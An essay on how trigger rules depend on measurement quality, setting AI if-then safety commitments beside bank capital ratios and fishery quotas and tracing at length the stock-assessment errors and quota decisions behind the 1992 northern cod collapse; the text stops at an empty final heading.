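# Immature Measurement and What Capital Rules, Fish Quotas and Other Trigger Regimes Can Teach AI Governance

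## What trigger rules need from their measurements

A trigger rule sets, in advance, a threshold for a measured quantity and the response required when the quantity crosses it. Regulators use such rules for banks, fisheries, nuclear plants and aircraft. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own, promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and lawmakers have begun to build on those promises. The older rules use measures that accountants and biologists have spent decades refining, though early versions of those measures were often poor. Tests of dangerous AI ability are only a few years old, and specialists disagree about what the scores mean.

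People fix the response beforehand because it is hard to decide well when the time comes to act. Closing a fishery puts people out of work and forcing a bank to raise capital costs its owners money, so anyone with a stake has reason to conclude that the danger is smaller than it looked. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes protection against this sort of motivated reasoning among its arguments for setting limits on AI risk ahead of time. But a rule that takes judgement out of the decision depends heavily on the measurement that triggers it.

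### The parts of a rule

Every trigger rule has four parts. The construct is the thing somebody wants to know about, and the indicator is the measured quantity that stands for it. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which somebody must act. The response is the action they must then take.

In US banking, the construct is a bank's ability to take losses without passing them on to the public fund that insures deposits. The indicator is a capital ratio, roughly the owners' money in the bank divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Under the federal regulation *Prompt Corrective Action* (eCFR, 2013), a bank whose total ratio falls below 8% is "undercapitalized" and has 45 days to file a plan for restoring its capital. The restrictions tighten as the ratio drops. The FDIC, the agency that insures the deposits, says in its manual *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019) that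 the aim is to minimize the fund's long-term losses.

For a fish population in US federal waters, the construct is the population's ability to replenish itself, and the indicator is an estimate of its biomass, the combined weight of the fish. For many populations, the threshold is half the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. Once a population falls below it, the regional fishery council has two years to develop a rebuilding plan, according to the National Academies' *Review of Federally Implemented Rebuilding Plans*.

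The AI example comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea and wrote a primer on it in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The construct is a model's ability to coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The indicators are tests of the model. If the model has the ability, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

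The bank's 8% is a value of the indicator, so anyone with the accounts can see which side of the line the bank is on. Karnofsky's 10%, by contrast, is a value of the construct, a probability that no test measures directly and that testers have to infer from the scores they have.

How accurate the indicator must be also depends on how abruptly the response changes. US law generally gives a depleted stock ten years to rebuild, and longer if it could not recover in ten even with no fishing. The National Academies review gives the example of a model stock with a long generation time. At 12% of its target biomass, the stock could just recover in ten years, so the fishery would in effect have to close. At 10%, the deadline jumped to more than 28 years, and fishing could continue at up to 80% of the maximum sustainable rate. The rule allows heavier fishing of the more depleted stock, and the difference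 between the two cases is within the ordinary error of a good estimate. Under Canada's default policy, as the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, or ICES (2022), describes it, managers reduce the fishing rate linearly from the full rate at 80% of the target biomass to zero at 40%. A small error in the estimate then produces a small error in the quota. Karnofsky's rule is much closer to an abrupt threshold than to Canada's gradual reduction.

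### If-then commitments and their models

Karnofsky's example is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have given safeguards in place if a model has a given capability, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published similar policies. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same commitment. The doubter expects it to require little beyond the testing.

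Advocates look to older regimes partly for a model and partly for a path to regulation. Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on the US biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous organisms. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out voluntary commitments, the workable ones would become industry standards, and regulation would follow. Numerical limits on danger can have official force, as they do in some other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator, which considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000.

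Yet Koessler and colleagues do not recommend copying those rules directly, because of measurement problems. A limit on risk itself would be the most principled trigger, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that. Developers can count the computing power used in training exactly, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. (The EU's AI Act uses it anyway, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.) Capability falls between the two, and for now they would make it the main trigger. Bank regulators face a similar tradeoff between measures that are easy to count and measures that track risk more closely, so they use both. The US rule applies a risk-weighted ratio and an unweighted leverage ratio, and a bank that falls short on either is undercapitalized. Supervisors can also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, whatever its ratios.

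### When a measurement is immature

An indicator is immature when its definition is disputed, its error is large or unknown, or few people have checked it against outcomes. Judging maturity involves four separate questions, and an indicator can do well on some and badly on others.

*Is the construct agreed?* Canadian policy sets a limit for each fish stock to avoid "serious harm" to it. Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Thresholds to Serious Harm*, found that official descriptions of serious harm varied in detail and had to pool them into one definition. Under some descriptions, harm is already happening below the limit, while under others the risk of harm starts to climb at the limit. Among the stocks that ICES reviewed, the biomass limit ranged from 1.3% to 38% of the unfished population. Species differ in how far they can safely decline, but the reviewers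 also found analysts sorting similar stocks into different categories.

With AI, the problem starts earlier, with defining what to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, argues that benchmarks differ from rulers because they measure abstract things that have no definite metric. The paper borrows a sequence from Wallach and colleagues that goes from a loose background concept to a written definition, then a test, then a score. "Can help build a weapon" is a loose concept, and its definition has to specify which weapon, who is being helped, and how much help counts. Many disagreements about scores are really about the definition.

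Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. One way to check it is to see whether a score moves with measures of related things and stays independent of unrelated ones. Some AI tests look weak by this standard. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general capability, so those benchmarks may measure little that is specific to safety.

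*How noisy is the score?* Noise, the error that scatters around the true value, is often larger than the instrument's stated uncertainty. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston et al., 2011) covers 17 species off the US Pacific coast. The uncertainty in an assessment's latest biomass estimate averaged 18%, but the variation between successive assessments of the same stock, in which scientists had changed their modelling choices, was 37%.

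Trigger rules need to account for bias, which is error that does not average out. If fishing boats get better at finding fish, the catch per day can hold steady while the population shrinks, and every population estimate that relies on catch per day will be too high. Something similar happened with Canada's northern cod before its collapse. AI tests can underestimate a model's abilities when testers fail to draw out everything it can do (the elicitation gap), or overestimate them when the model has memorized similar problems.

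*Has the measurement been checked against outcomes?* *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a question of criterion validity, the match between a score and some external sign of the construct. Banks fail often enough for economists to compare past capital ratios with later failures. Fish stocks are harder to check because old biomass estimates are usually corrected by newer estimates. For weapons advice from AI models, Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment, though nobody can run it. Determined amateurs would get a model, a control group would get everything else, and researchers would count how many in each group produced and released the weapon. Marentette and colleagues raise a similar problem for fish, that scientists may be unable to place the limit precisely until the serious harm it exists to prevent has occurred.

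None of the four questions depends on who objects to the number. A sound measure can still cause a fight because money depends on it. ICES notes that in the US system, a rebuilding plan for one weak species can force boats to give up catch of a healthy species that swims with it. The boats' owners will naturally scrutinize the weak species' numbers. The inexactness of fish counts also often leads to disbelief or mistrust, according to the Center for American Progress' *Counting Fish 101*. A fair test of an objection is whether a biologist with no stake in the fishery would raise it.

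A lack of complaints from the fleet doesn't show that a stock estimate is accurate either, because an estimate that is too high gives the fleet a bigger quota and no reason to object. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar problem in AI, where a fixed limit on risk rewards developers for producing low estimates of that risk.

### What noise costs and what bias costs

Some arithmetic shows why noise and bias need separate treatment. Suppose a rule fires when the estimated biomass falls below a limit B, and each estimate equals the true biomass times a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. This is a lognormal error, and for small values *s* is roughly the typical percentage error. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) explains how fishery managers on the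 US West Coast treat scientific uncertainty in much the same way.

Suppose the true biomass is half of B, so the stock is clearly in trouble. The rule fails to fire only if the random factor exceeds 2, which means its logarithm exceeds 0.693. With *s* = 0.2, that is about 3.5 standard deviations out and happens about 0.03% of the time. With *s* = 0.7, it is one standard deviation out and happens about 16% of the time. The larger value of *s* is realistic. The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019) had been using 0.36 for its best-assessed stocks, and it doubled and quadrupled that for stocks with poorer data.

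A stock standing exactly at B is a harder case, because half of all estimates will come out above the line whatever the value of *s*. The remedy is a buffer, a gap between the line that triggers the response and the level one wants to avoid. To hold misses to 5%, managers must put the line at

B × exp(1.645 × *s*)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. That gives 1.39B when *s* is 0.2 and 3.16B when *s* is 0.7. European fisheries scientists use this same formula, which Magnusson, in *Bpa*, the manual page for a piece of fisheries software, sets out, and in practice ICES usually puts its precautionary line at 1.4 times the limit. An *s* of 0.36, the spread between repeated assessments on the Pacific coast, would call for 1.8.

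Accepting a 5% chance of overfishing is a policy choice. Ralston et al. calculated that managers who accept a 40% chance need to cut the catch by only 9% to account for uncertainty. With the same uncertainty, managers who accept a 5% chance would need to cut it by about 45%.

Buffers also cause false alarms. Under the usual US definition, a stock at twice B is exactly at its target level. With *s* = 0.2 and the line at 1.39B, the rule fires on this healthy stock about 3% of the time, but with *s* = 0.7 and the line at 3.16B, it fires about 74% of the time. For the council's poorest data, with *s* at 1.44, the line would have to be at 10.7B. ICES found that the median of its limits was a tenth of the unfished population. If B were at that level, the rule would fire about half the time on a stock that nobody had ever fished. When measurements are noisy enough, a buffer that prevents misses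 leaves the rule unable to distinguish good years from bad.

For AI the direction reverses because the danger lies above the line, so Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show a model getting near the capability. We can use the formula to calculate how near only after estimating *s*.

These figures assume that the errors scatter evenly. Suppose every estimate also runs 50% too high and nobody knows it. With *s* = 0.2 and the line at 1.39B, the rule then misses a stock at B about 65% of the time, rather than the 5% its designers planned for. More data with the same bias makes this worse. If managers average four independent surveys that share the bias, *s* halves to 0.1, the formula lets them lower the line to 1.18B, and the rule misses the stock 99% of the time. The crude measure with *s* = 0.7 would miss it only about 14% of the time, because its much larger buffer happens to absorb most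 of the bias. Managers could correct for the bias if they knew about it, but finding it requires a comparison with something outside the measurement, and immature indicators have seldom been checked that way.

Bank and fishery regulators worked for years with similarly immature indicators, some of them under binding rules, and made expensive mistakes. It is an open question which lessons from their experience apply to AI. The answer bears on another open question, whether weak measurement is a reason to delay binding AI triggers until the tests improve or to adopt them early.

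## Fish quotas and the first stock assessments, 1970–1977

The first catch quotas in the Northwest Atlantic took effect in 1970. They came from the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries (ICNAF), a treaty body founded in 1950 to regulate fishing between West Greenland and New England. Its scientists had carried out their first analytical stock assessments only the year before, according to Kulka's *History and Description of the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries*. A total allowable catch (TAC) works as a trigger rule. The indicator is the catch that fleets report, and fishing must stop when it reaches the TAC. The threshold also depends on measurement, because somebody has to estimate how many fish there are before deciding how many the fleets may take.

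### Maximum sustainable yield

ICNAF's treaty set the goal of a "maximum sustained catch", which biologists now call maximum sustainable yield, or MSY. The idea took shape in the 1930s and spread in the 1950s with surplus production models, as Tsikliras and Froese (2019) recount. The best known of these models, which the American biologist Milner Schaefer published in 1954, treats a stock as a single mass of fish and ignores their ages:

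dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

Here B is the biomass, K is the biomass the environment can support, r is the growth rate of a very small stock, and C is the catch. A small stock adds little weight each year because it has few fish, and a stock near K adds little because it has little room left to grow. Growth peaks at B = K/2, and the peak, rK/4, is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). If r is 0.4 and K is a million tons, fleets can take 100,000 tons a year indefinitely from a stock of 500,000 tons.

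The model was attractive because it needed only records of catch and fishing effort. If catch per unit of effort is proportional to biomass, and the stock can sustain each year's catch, then catch per unit of effort falls in a straight line, a − bE, as effort E rises. The MSY is then a²/4b. When these assumptions fail, the estimate tends to be too high. While a fleet is expanding, part of its catch comes from running the stock down, and the model counts that part as growth. If boats get better at finding fish, catch per unit of effort can also stay high while the stock declines.

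Gulland and Boerema (1973), who worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, worried in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* about the consequences of slightly overestimating the catch a stock can sustain. A stock below the MSY level produces less as it shrinks, so a fixed catch slightly above what it can sustain makes it shrink faster and faster. Suppose managers of the stock above set the quota at 110,000 tons, 10% too high. After ten years the stock has fallen from 500,000 tons to about 387,000, a decline that a noisy survey could easily miss. After twenty it is below 90,000, and in the twenty-second year it cannot supply the quota. Gulland and Boerema also noted that even a correct quota can start the same decline if a few bad breeding years reduce the stock and the catch stays the same.

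### Reconstructing a year class

The second method, virtual population analysis, uses the ages of the fish. Scientists can read a cod's age from the rings in its ear bones and sample the landings to estimate how many fish of each age the fleets caught. *Virtual population assessments of cod in ICNAF Divisions 3K and 3L* (Wells, 1972) used records going back to 1955 for the cod off eastern Newfoundland.

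The analysis follows a year class, meaning all the fish born in one year, and works backwards. The fish alive at the start of a year must equal the survivors at the end, plus the catch, plus the fish that died of other causes. Scientists have estimates of the catch, but they have to assume the natural deaths. For cod they usually assume a natural mortality rate, M, of 0.2, which kills about 18% of the fish in a year without fishing. In a shortcut that the British scientist John Pope published in 1972, the number of fish alive at age *a* is

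N(a) = N(a+1) × e^0.2 + C(a) × e^0.1

where C(a) is the catch at that age. The formula treats the whole catch as if fleets took it in the middle of the year. It therefore adds back a full year of natural deaths for the survivors and half a year for the fish that were caught.

The calculation has to start from the latest year, for which scientists have no later count to work back from. They assume a fishing mortality rate, F, and divide that year's catch by the share of the stock that this rate would remove. With natural mortality at 0.2, fleets catch 20% of the fish in a year at an F of 0.25, 36% at an F of 0.5, and 58% at an F of 1.0.

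Suppose fleets catch 100 million fish from a year class at age 4, 250 million at age 5, 180 million at age 6, 100 million at age 7 and, in the latest year, 50 million at age 8. The table gives the number alive at the start of each year, in millions, for three assumed values of F in the latest year.

| Age | F = 0.25 | F = 0.5 | F = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,499 | 1,256 | 1,137 |
| 5 | 1,137 | 938 | 841 |
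| 6 | 704 | 541 | 462 |
| 7 | 414 | 280 | 215 |
| 8 (latest year) | 248 | 139 | 86 |
| 9 (next year) | 158 | 69 | 26 |

The three estimates of the year class at age 4 are within about a third of one another, because most of each total is fish that have since been caught or died naturally. At age 8 the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. For the fish that will be alive next year, which the quota applies to, the highest estimate is six times the lowest.

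If the true fishing mortality (F) was 1.0 and the scientists assumed 0.5, they would estimate 69 million survivors when there were only 26 million. A quota meant to hold F to 0.2 would then allow a catch of about 11 million fish, which would push F to about 0.65. The number of younger fish is even harder to estimate, because a year class that has not yet entered the fishery has no catches to add up.

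Each new year of catch data helps correct the guess about F by moving the uncertain year further into the past, but it does not correct the assumption about natural deaths (M). If the true M is 0.3, the middle estimate at age 4 should be 1,657 million instead of 1,256 million, and more catch data will not reveal this error.

Little evidence supported the guesses about F in the early 1970s. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, describe the early attempts to calibrate the analysis for northern cod, the big stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, as "at best tenuous". Research surveys by Canadian, West German and Soviet ships covered only a few years. In some cases scientists worked out the final F from the catch by assuming fishing effort had stayed about the same, a risky assumption when more than a dozen countries were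 fishing the stock.

### From mesh rules to quotas

For most of its first two decades, ICNAF mainly regulated the mesh size of nets. From 1953, boats fishing for haddock off New England had to use a mesh of at least 114 millimetres so that young fish could escape and grow. The mesh rules did not limit the number of boats, and the catch in the ICNAF area rose from 1.7 million tons when the treaty took effect to 3.9 million in 1968, according to *Fishery Regulations in the ICNAF Area* (1973). By 1967 the catch per unit of effort was already falling.

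In 1965, ICNAF's advisers Wilfred Templeman and John Gulland told the commission that it needed to control the amount of fishing directly, and that quotas were the least difficult way. Agreement took four more years, and some of the resistance was about evidence. Kulka quotes Spain's commerce minister telling the 1966 meeting that any regulation "must necessarily have a technical and scientific basis", while stressing how much the industry depended on ICNAF waters. Spanish boats caught about 131,000 tons of northern cod in 1968.

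The first quotas, for 1970, covered haddock off Nova Scotia and New England. Halliday and Pinhorn's *North Atlantic Fishery Management Systems* describes how ICNAF gained the power to divide a quota among countries in 1971, and how nearly every stock with a significant fishery had a total allowable catch by 1974. The haddock quotas came after the stocks had already been damaged. ICNAF's scientists had recommended in 1969 that nobody fish for haddock on Georges Bank, off New England, but fleets took about 12,000 tons there in 1970. Scientific uncertainty made a compromise somewhat easier to defend. Haddock had produced seven poor year classes in a row, and the earliest came from a spawning stock as large as the one that had produced the very strong classes of 1962 and 1963. Gulland and Boerema thought it sensible to rebuild the stock but could not promise that even a complete closure would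 bring more young fish.

Northern cod got its first quota in 1973, but the limit was so far above what the fleets could find that it restrained almost nobody. ICNAF's *Nominal catches (1965-74) by country and stock area* (1976) lists a TAC of 665,500 tons and a catch of 354,509 tons for that year, and a TAC of 656,700 tons and a catch of 372,647 tons for 1974. Of the countries with a share in 1973, only the Soviet Union filled it. Portugal caught 76,004 tons of its 121,384, and Canada 44,137 of its 161,064.

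The catches were still far too high for the stock. Baird and colleagues report that later reconstructions put F close to 1.0 in those years, and they calculate that taking the full quotas would have pushed it well above that. Yet the scientists had set the quotas to produce Fmax, the rate that gives the largest catch from each young fish entering the fishery, which is well below 1.0 for cod, so they must have believed there were far more fish than there were. ICNAF then cut the TAC to 554,000 tons for 1975 and 300,000 for 1976, and its scientists advised 160,000 for 1977, less than a quarter of the first quota. The pattern was similar for cod off West Greenland, where the catch fell from more than 380,000 tons in 1968 to 47,935 in 1974, when the quota was 107,000. For 1977 the scientists advised no catch there at all.

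Political pressure does not seem to be the main reason the first northern cod quotas were so high, since the scientists' own calculations pointed to a high figure. But the negotiators had little reason to question the figure. They divided each TAC mainly according to past catches, with allowances for coastal states and countries with developing fisheries, and a large total made it easier to satisfy everyone. A government that disliked its share could lodge an objection and ignore the rule. Participants disagreed about whether national interests also affected the science. Some thought ICNAF's scientists worked too close to the negotiations, while others said national interests showed in the discussions but left the advice largely free of bias.

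The scientists were right about the direction of the problem before they could measure its size. At their January 1972 meeting they judged that fleets were probably fishing the major cod stocks, especially the northern ones, harder than the rate that gives the largest long-term catch, and ICNAF published their call for catch limits. A rule that cut the catch by a fixed fraction every year until the catch rate recovered would not have required a count of the fish. ICNAF tried something similar in 1976, when it called for distant-water fleets to spend 40% fewer days than in 1973 fishing for cod and other bottom fish from Labrador to Nova Scotia. The rule lasted only one year, too short for Halliday and Pinhorn to judge whether it worked.

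### North Sea herring

Across the Atlantic, the main problem was a lack of authority. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission agreed in 1970 to add catch quotas to its powers, but every member government had to approve the change, which took until 1974. Meanwhile, it closed the North Sea herring fishery for parts of the year, with exemptions. In 1971 the closure covered May and six weeks from late August, and each country could still take 1,000 tons for food or bait.

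The first herring quota ran from July 1974 to June 1975. Objections then kept the rules for the second half of 1975 and for 1976 from taking effect. In 1976 the British and Norwegian delegations said the quotas were, in effect, "all but worthless" unless countries reported their catches better. Poor reports also harm the stock assessment, because virtual population analysis estimates the stock from recorded catches. Quotas give skippers a reason to under-report, so a quota can make the assessment it is based on less accurate. Coastal governments closed the herring fishery altogether in 1977, and it stayed shut until the early 1980s.

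Better assessments would have done little for the herring quota, because members could refuse it. For northern cod, governments had a rule in force, but the number in it was wrong. Kulka concludes that the limits for many stocks in the Northwest Atlantic came too late and were too loose. *Management and Developement of Fisheries in the North Atlantic* (1973) argued that quotas would have been easier to introduce a few years earlier, before several major stocks were depressed.

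### Larkin's epitaph and a more cautious target

Peter Larkin, a biologist at the University of British Columbia, attacked the goal itself, arguing in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977) that fishing for the maximum puts stocks at too much risk. Heavy fishing removes the older fish, so spawning comes to depend on a few young age groups and a run of bad years can do lasting harm. A stock managed as one unit is often a mixture of local populations, and a fishing rate that suits the average can wipe out the least productive ones. Managers also cannot take the maximum from every species at once when some eat others. Larkin added that the concept ignores the cost of catching the fish and is vulnerable to political pressure, partly because it gives no guidance on how to share the catch.

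Most of these objections would hold even if scientists could count fish perfectly, because they concern the choice of construct. Gulland and Boerema had made the related point in 1973 that biology alone cannot determine which catch is best. They suggested that scientists present a range of options. In their hypothetical example, the options for a single stock ran from 50,000 to 110,000 tons, depending on whether managers wanted the most fish or the most profit and on how strongly the number of young fish depended on the number of adults. Despite the objections to MSY, most regional fisheries bodies now use it as a reference point.

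ICNAF's scientists were already moving to a lower target. As a fleet fishes harder, each extra unit of effort adds less to the catch, and at Fmax it adds nothing. The new target, F0.1, is the rate at which an extra unit of effort adds a tenth as much as it would in a barely fished stock. Gulland and Boerema called the 10% figure arbitrary, but once managers accept it, anyone with data on growth and natural mortality can calculate the rate. ICNAF had used F0.1 for Georges Bank herring by 1972, and in 1975 its scientists recommended it over Fmax. For northern cod, F0.1 was 0.2, which removes about 16% of the fish each year. The 1977 quota was the first for northern cod to use it.

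A lower rate leaves some room for error, but F0.1 fixes only the share of the stock that fleets may take. To set a quota in tons, managers multiply that share by the estimated size of the stock, so an estimate twice the true size doubles the quota. When Canada took control of most of the northern cod grounds in 1977, managers chose an even lower rate, 0.16, to let the stock rebuild, but they still had to apply it to an estimate of the stock's size.

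## Overestimated stocks and the collapse of Northern cod

The target fishing rate of 0.16 was meant to raise northern cod's spawning stock, the fish old enough to breed, to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tons. For a decade managers set quotas close to what their scientists advised, and the fleets mostly stayed within them. The stock collapsed anyway, and on 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister closed the fishery. Until 1988 the main problem was that scientists overestimated how many fish there were. From 1989 they had much better estimates, but ministers set quotas that allowed fishing far above the target rate.

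### Growth and forecasts

At first the 200-mile limit seemed to work. Foreign boats took a much smaller share, strong year classes matured, and managers raised the quota from 135,000 tons in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. In 1983 scientists at the federal Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) thought the spawning stock had reached its target, so they raised the advised fishing mortality rate for 1984 from 0.16 to 0.2, the F0.1 level.

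People planned on further growth. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, describes heavy borrowing for boats and processing plants after 1977. In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby forecast that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tons by 1987, but the quota never went above 266,000. A forecast like that can do harm even if nobody uses it to set a quota, because owners who have borrowed to expand still have loans to repay when scientists recommend a cut.

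Emery's catch figures, in thousands of tons, cover an offshore and an inshore fishery. The offshore catch came mainly from trawlers, which worked in winter, when the cod gathered to spawn. Inshore fishers used traps, gillnets and lines in summer, when the cod came to the coast to feed.

| Year | Quota | Total catch | Offshore | Inshore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 | 57 | 81 |
| 1980 | 180 | 176 | 79 | 97 |
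| 1982 | 230 | 230 | 117 | 113 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 | 135 | 98 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 | 179 | 72 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 168 | 101 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 151 | 103 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 106 | 113 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 90 | 60 |

Between 1982 and 1986 the inshore catch fell by more than a third while the offshore catch rose by half. Inshore fishers said the trawlers were taking the fish before they could reach the coast. Government scientists attributed the poor inshore season of 1985 to cold water. The fishers' evidence was not conclusive, since a catch total also depends on the weather and on how many people go fishing. The inshore catch was back up to 113,000 tons in 1990, when the stock was already declining. But inshore catches were evidence independent of the trawlers, and DFO's assessment included no inshore index.

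### How the estimate went wrong

Virtual population analysis still needed a value of F for the latest year, but by the 1980s scientists no longer had to guess it. They tried different values and looked for the one whose reconstructed stock best matched a separate index of abundance. Baird and colleagues, who assessed the stock for DFO, describe two such indices, one based on the trawlers' catch per unit of effort and the other on a research vessel's annual autumn surveys, which began in 1978.

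The method relied heavily on judgement. The assessors looked for a high correlation, a sensible pattern of errors in recent years and a fitted line that passed close to zero, but these criteria nearly always favoured different values of F. The two indices also disagreed, as the survey always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The assessors usually chose a figure about midway between the two, and Baird and colleagues concede that there was no justification for preferring either data set.

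Taking the midpoint of the two indices makes sense if both are noisy, but if one is biased, the midpoint keeps half the bias. Suppose the survey correctly implies a stock of 1 million tons and the catch rates imply 1.6 million. The compromise of 1.3 million will be about 30% too high every year that the bias lasts.

The catch rates were biased for two reasons. The first is that trawler crews were getting better at catching cod. Their catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, while according to later assessments the stock grew about 2.5 times, even measured from its low point in the mid-1970s to 1984. Baird and colleagues attribute part of the rise in catch rates to changes in the fleet's efficiency, and the assessors later dropped 1978 to 1982 from the index.

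The second reason is that trawlers go where the fish are. Cod gather in dense schools, so an hour's catch depends on how many fish are in the schools that the crews find. If the stock shrinks into a smaller area, crews can go on filling their nets. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability and often write it as

U = qB^β

where U is the catch rate, B is the biomass and q is a constant. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in step with the stock. If β is 0.5 and the stock halves, the catch rate falls by only 29%. An assessor who assumes that β is 1 will conclude that 71% of the fish remain and overestimate the stock by about 41%. A research vessel is less exposed to this problem because it also tows its net through water where the crews of fishing boats would not bother to look.

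The survey then failed as well. In autumn 1986 it gave a far higher figure than in earlier years, which brought it close to the catch rates. The assessors had some reason to believe the new figure, because the earlier surveys may have been too low. The water had been unusually cold during the 1984 and 1985 surveys, and survey catches of some lightly fished flatfish had also fallen in those years. But Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich (1997), in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, point out that the stock could not have grown that much in one year.

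The 1987 assessment, which included the 1986 survey, put the cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tons and fishing mortality (F) at 0.21, just above the target of 0.2. Baird and colleagues give two figures for the 1988 catch this implied, 266,000 and about 290,000 tons. By 1990 the assessors had cut their estimate of the 1986 stock to about 60% of the 1987 figure, or roughly 900,000 tons. A quota meant to take 16% of the larger stock would take about 27% of the smaller one. With natural mortality at 0.2, this would raise F to about 0.36.

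### Warnings in 1986 and 1987

The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association paid for the first outside review, which Derek Keats and other researchers at Memorial University wrote in 1986. They concluded that DFO had consistently underestimated fishing mortality and that there were far fewer cod than it believed. DFO officials dismissed the work as superficial. The review had taken four weeks, and the association wanted the trawlers cut back.

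But George Winters, a scientist with no stake in the inshore fishery, made much the same case that year. He headed the DFO division in Newfoundland that studied herring-like fish, shellfish and marine mammals. In a memo, he argued that the assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He also criticized their habit of choosing a midpoint without seriously considering that both indices might be biased in the same direction, or that one was biased and should be dropped. Winters found that inshore catches tended to be lower when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock, which supported the fishers' complaint.

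DFO's scientific advisory committee, CAFSAC, discussed these questions in November 1986 and accepted that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock every year since 1977. On the revised figures, the catches that matched the target rate were 30% to 70% lower than those it had advised. But the committee also called the uncertainty "not unusual" for cod stocks in the Northwest Atlantic, and repeated the June assessment's account of a growing stock. Comparing the size of the uncertainty with that of other stocks did not address the main problem, which was that the errors had all gone in the same direction.

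CAFSAC recommended research into the biases, including how many fish the crews threw back. By 1995 DFO had still not done some of that work. Hutchings and colleagues suspect that the 1986 survey removed the urgency, since it seemed to show the stock was in excellent shape. A second independent review, by Alverson and others in 1987, found that the data were consistent with a twofold range in fishing mortality (F). With that much uncertainty, the same quota could have been on target or could have taken nearly twice the intended share of the fish.

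### Quotas after the correction, 1989–1992

In autumn 1988 the assessors adopted ADAPT, a more objective way of fitting the model to the indices. They also had more data, and the survey figure for 1986 now looked like an outlier. Early in 1989 they calculated that fishing at the target rate would yield a catch of 125,000 tons, less than half the previous quota.

The minister set the quota at 235,000 tons to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size", according to the decision quoted by Emery. The fleets caught 253,000 tons, about twice the catch at the target rate. Taking twice the share of the fish requires a fishing mortality rate (F) of about 0.45. The larger catch can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the target and actual rates in 1989, without any further error in the assessment.

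The government also appointed a panel under Leslie Harris, whose *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) put F at 0.45 or higher and concluded that it had been at least double the intended rate since 1977. The panel thought DFO scientists had been overconfident and "lulled by false data signals", and that they could have treated the inshore fishers' scepticism as a warning. It wanted F cut immediately to 0.30 at most, and then to 0.20 as soon as feasible. Even so, it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

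According to the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod (1990), the government accepted all but two of Harris's 29 recommendations. Emery counts three that it could not accommodate, and the third was a further cut to the 1990 quota, which stayed at about 199,000 tons.

For 1991, CAFSAC calculated that fishing at the scientists' target rate would mean a catch of 100,000 tons. A transitional rule, which set each quota halfway between the target catch and the current quota, gave 150,000. A catch of 170,000 would mean an F of 0.40, twice the target. But CAFSAC also advised that the target rate need not be reached that year, so the committee of industry and government representatives that advised on quotas left out the 100,000-ton option and considered only 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000. The minister chose 190,000, which by CAFSAC's figures meant fishing at more than twice the target rate.

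The assessment was better than in 1987 but still too hopeful, so ministers were not simply overruling alarmed scientists. The 1986 and 1987 year classes looked strong, and U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, an account from shortly before the closure, anticipated further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tons.

In 1991 the fleets could not fill the quota, and the inshore fleet caught only about half its allowance. In February 1992 the government lowered that year's quota to 120,000 tons. By then scientists were finding very few adult fish. They estimated the spawning stock at 72,000 to 110,000 tons, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. In 1989 and 1991 combined, the fleets had caught about 178,000 tons more than the target rate allowed. That excess was larger than the entire remaining spawning stock, though not all of those fish would have survived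 to spawn.

### The dispute over causes

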